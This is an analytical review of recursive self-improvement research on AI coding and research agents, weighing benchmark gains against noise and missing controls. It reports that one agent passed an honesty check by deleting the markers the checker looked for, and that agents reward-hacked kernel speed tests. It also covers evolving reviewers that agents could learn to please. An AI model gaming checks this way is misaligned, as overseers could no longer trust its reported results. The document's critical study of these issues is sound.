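After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed the same, but the agents had given themselves better tools, such as one for replacing particular lines instead of a whole file, and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Some of the improvement carried over from one benchmark to the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20%.

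Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement mattered by running a version in which the first agent wrote every change. Its early gains soon tapered off, and it finished behind the full system on both benchmarks. This suggests that letting the editor change helped over the run. But the two versions were soon editing different agents, so this isn't a swap test, and the self-improving version may have reached agents that were easier to improve. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which scores higher on coding tasks is also better at editing its own code.

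They also report that one agent gamed its own check. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, it got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) is a successor whose developers questioned the assumption that a good coder is a good self-improver. They found that an agent's own success rate is a poor predictor of what its descendants achieve, according to Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls "clade-level metaproductivity". A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, and the measure is

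successes in the clade / attempts in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its children pass 27 of 60, while agent B passes 10 of 20 and its children pass 42 of 60. A search that ranks agents by their own scores picks A, which has 60% to B's 50%. The clade measure includes the children's results, giving A 39 out of 80 (49%) and B 52 out of 80 (65%), so a search that uses it continues from B.

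The measure is a sensible guide to where to search next, but it doesn't isolate an agent's skill at making improvements. B's children may do well because B's code is easy to extend, even if B is no better than A at editing code. Researchers could test this by having A and B each edit the same third agent.

### Evaluators that change during the search

Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine on the same search method, but let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. In their software experiments, the search rewrites both a coding agent and an AI reviewer that grades its patches. In each stage, one fixed reviewer grades every patch while the search tests possible replacements on a separate set of patches that had already been accepted or rejected. A replacement takes over only if it does better than the current reviewer on that set. The program then deletes every score that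 depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

The separate set provides an external check on the reviewer. Without one, the reviewer could become more lenient as the coding agent learned to get its approval, and scores would rise with no improvement in the code. An overly lenient reviewer would accept patches already known to be bad, so it shouldn't be selected. The check covers only the qualities that the set's accept-or-reject labels capture.

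Iacob and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on DeepSWE, a software benchmark. Their best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches had found similarly good agents at equal cost, but the search with the fixed evaluator found nothing better after that. The reported percentages are consistent with 112 attempts. The gap would then be eight attempts, which is small enough to be luck.

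The anchor is harder to apply to work without objective answers. Iacob and colleagues also evolved an agent that writes mathematical proofs, and graded its proofs with a panel that included the system's own evolved grader. Chen and colleagues note that without that grader the agent scored 4.03, about the same as the human-built system's 4.08.

### Seven improvements in eight days

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a research agent, which is closer to an improver than a ticket sorter or a coding assistant is. Their company, Weco AI, builds research agents that take a program and a way to score it, then repeatedly rewrite the program to raise its score. In their system, AIDE², an inner loop runs such an agent on research tasks and an outer loop rewrites the agent.

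Each candidate agent gets a fixed budget in dollars per task. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, solving optimization problems from programming contests and improving the harnesses of other agents. The candidate sees a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution per task, which the program scores on hidden data. The candidate replaces the current agent only if its average hidden score is higher. About a quarter of the working candidates that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public scores.

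The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, which raised the average hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

Seven accepted changes may sound like steady progress, but a loop that measures nothing except noise will accept changes too. If no rewrite is any better and the scores differ only by independent luck, the chance that the nth score is the highest so far is 1/n. Chen and colleagues use this to calculate the expected number of acceptances among 99 useless proposals:

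1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Srikanth and colleagues' two other full runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, so the number of acceptances is weak evidence of improvement. The case for AIDE² rests on benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

| Benchmark (higher is better) | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent, from step 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
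| MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly improved on the stripped-down agent the run started from, including in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. Its advantage over the human-designed agent is less consistent. The gaps on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are about the size of the measurement error or smaller. The gap on ALE-Bench is large, but the human-designed agent did no better than the starting agent on that benchmark. The weather result comes from one task run three times, and the human-designed agent's scores varied widely between runs.

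Most of the improvement came by step 47. After that, the score rose another 77 points on ALE-Bench, barely changed on FML-Bench and fell slightly on the other two benchmarks. This looks more like levelling off than acceleration, though two checkpoints are too few to show the shape of the curve.

The changes are ordinary good engineering. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far, while the final one divides its attempts among five strategies. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and leaves more of the budget for new attempts. A new rule to avoid picking a solution with a lucky score never changed the agent's choice in the held-out runs.

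### Less reward hacking along the way

Selecting agents by score could favor those that exploit the scoring rules. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this on another kind of task that the loop had not used, writing kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). The agents tried to make each kernel fast in an isolated test, and the researchers then put the kernels into programs that train AI models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in the isolated test but lost over half of that speedup, or crashed, during training.

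By this measure, the starting agent hacked 21 of 38 combinations of kernel and training program (55%), the agent from step 47 hacked 15 (39%), and the final agent hacked 12 (32%). The human-designed agent hacked 15 (39%). The drop from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the final agent hacked only three fewer combinations than the human-designed agent, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse their order.

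The measure also counts failures that aren't reward hacking, such as a kernel that slows down inside a training program for reasons the agent had no way to test. Some of the drop may therefore mean that later agents wrote sturdier code. One likely cause of the drop is that the final agent reminds its model in every coding prompt that a hidden test will follow and that solutions should generalize. The loop never measured reward hacking, but selection by hidden scores would tend to favour an instruction like this. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test which rewrites produced the drop.

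### Putting the new agent in charge

The human-designed agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every rewrite in the eight-day run. The agents it improved never took over that job, so despite the paper's title, the main run was repeated optimization with a fixed improver.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the recursive step separately, in what they call the "ignition test". They compared the agent from step 47 with the human-designed agent as the outer loop. Each did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The step-47 agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. They say more runs would be too expensive.

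A clear win would have shown only one step of recursion. To show that improvement compounds, the researchers would have to make the winner the new improver, let it produce a successor, repeat the test, and find that each new improver had a larger advantage than the one before.

### How often researchers run the test

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver, and 23 of the 26 report some related comparison. Only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget. The later improver did better in three of them. The fourth, STOP, had mixed results because its gains depended on the model.

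One of those three is MetaRSI. Its developers made two copies of the same system and had the original improver work on one and an updated improver work on the other. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, so one update made the improver almost 50% more productive. This is good evidence that recursion can happen, but it doesn't show whether a second update would add as much as the first.

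The audit also found that only 22% of the studies ran their full loop at least twice and tested the results properly. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and people found many errors in the sample of its first pass that they rechecked. The count of four is more reliable because an independent coder reviewed all the improver comparisons.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a broader survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. But the studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

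### Whole laboratories

When AI companies discuss recursive self-improvement, they usually mean something much larger than a prompt loop. Another survey, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), summarizes an Anthropic essay that describes stages of increasing autonomy. At first, people write all the code. Then chatbots, and later coding agents, take over parts of the work. Agents now delegate tasks to other agents, and in the last stage they would design and train their own successors.

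Figures about this kind of progress measure whole research operations, with new weights, new data, more chips and people who choose the direction. An operation that can train a new model has far more room to improve than a loop that only edits a fixed model's prompts, so its gains need not level off at the same point. Faster progress at a laboratory may also come from a larger computing budget, so it is not evidence that gains from prompt loops compound.

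The share of research that AI does is also a poor measure of recursion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI participation alone doesn't demonstrate a sustained cycle of improvement. Suppose AI takes over half the work on every project and does it instantly, while the other half takes as long as before. Projects then finish twice as fast, and the pace stays there. It would keep rising only if the extra research also shortened the remaining half.
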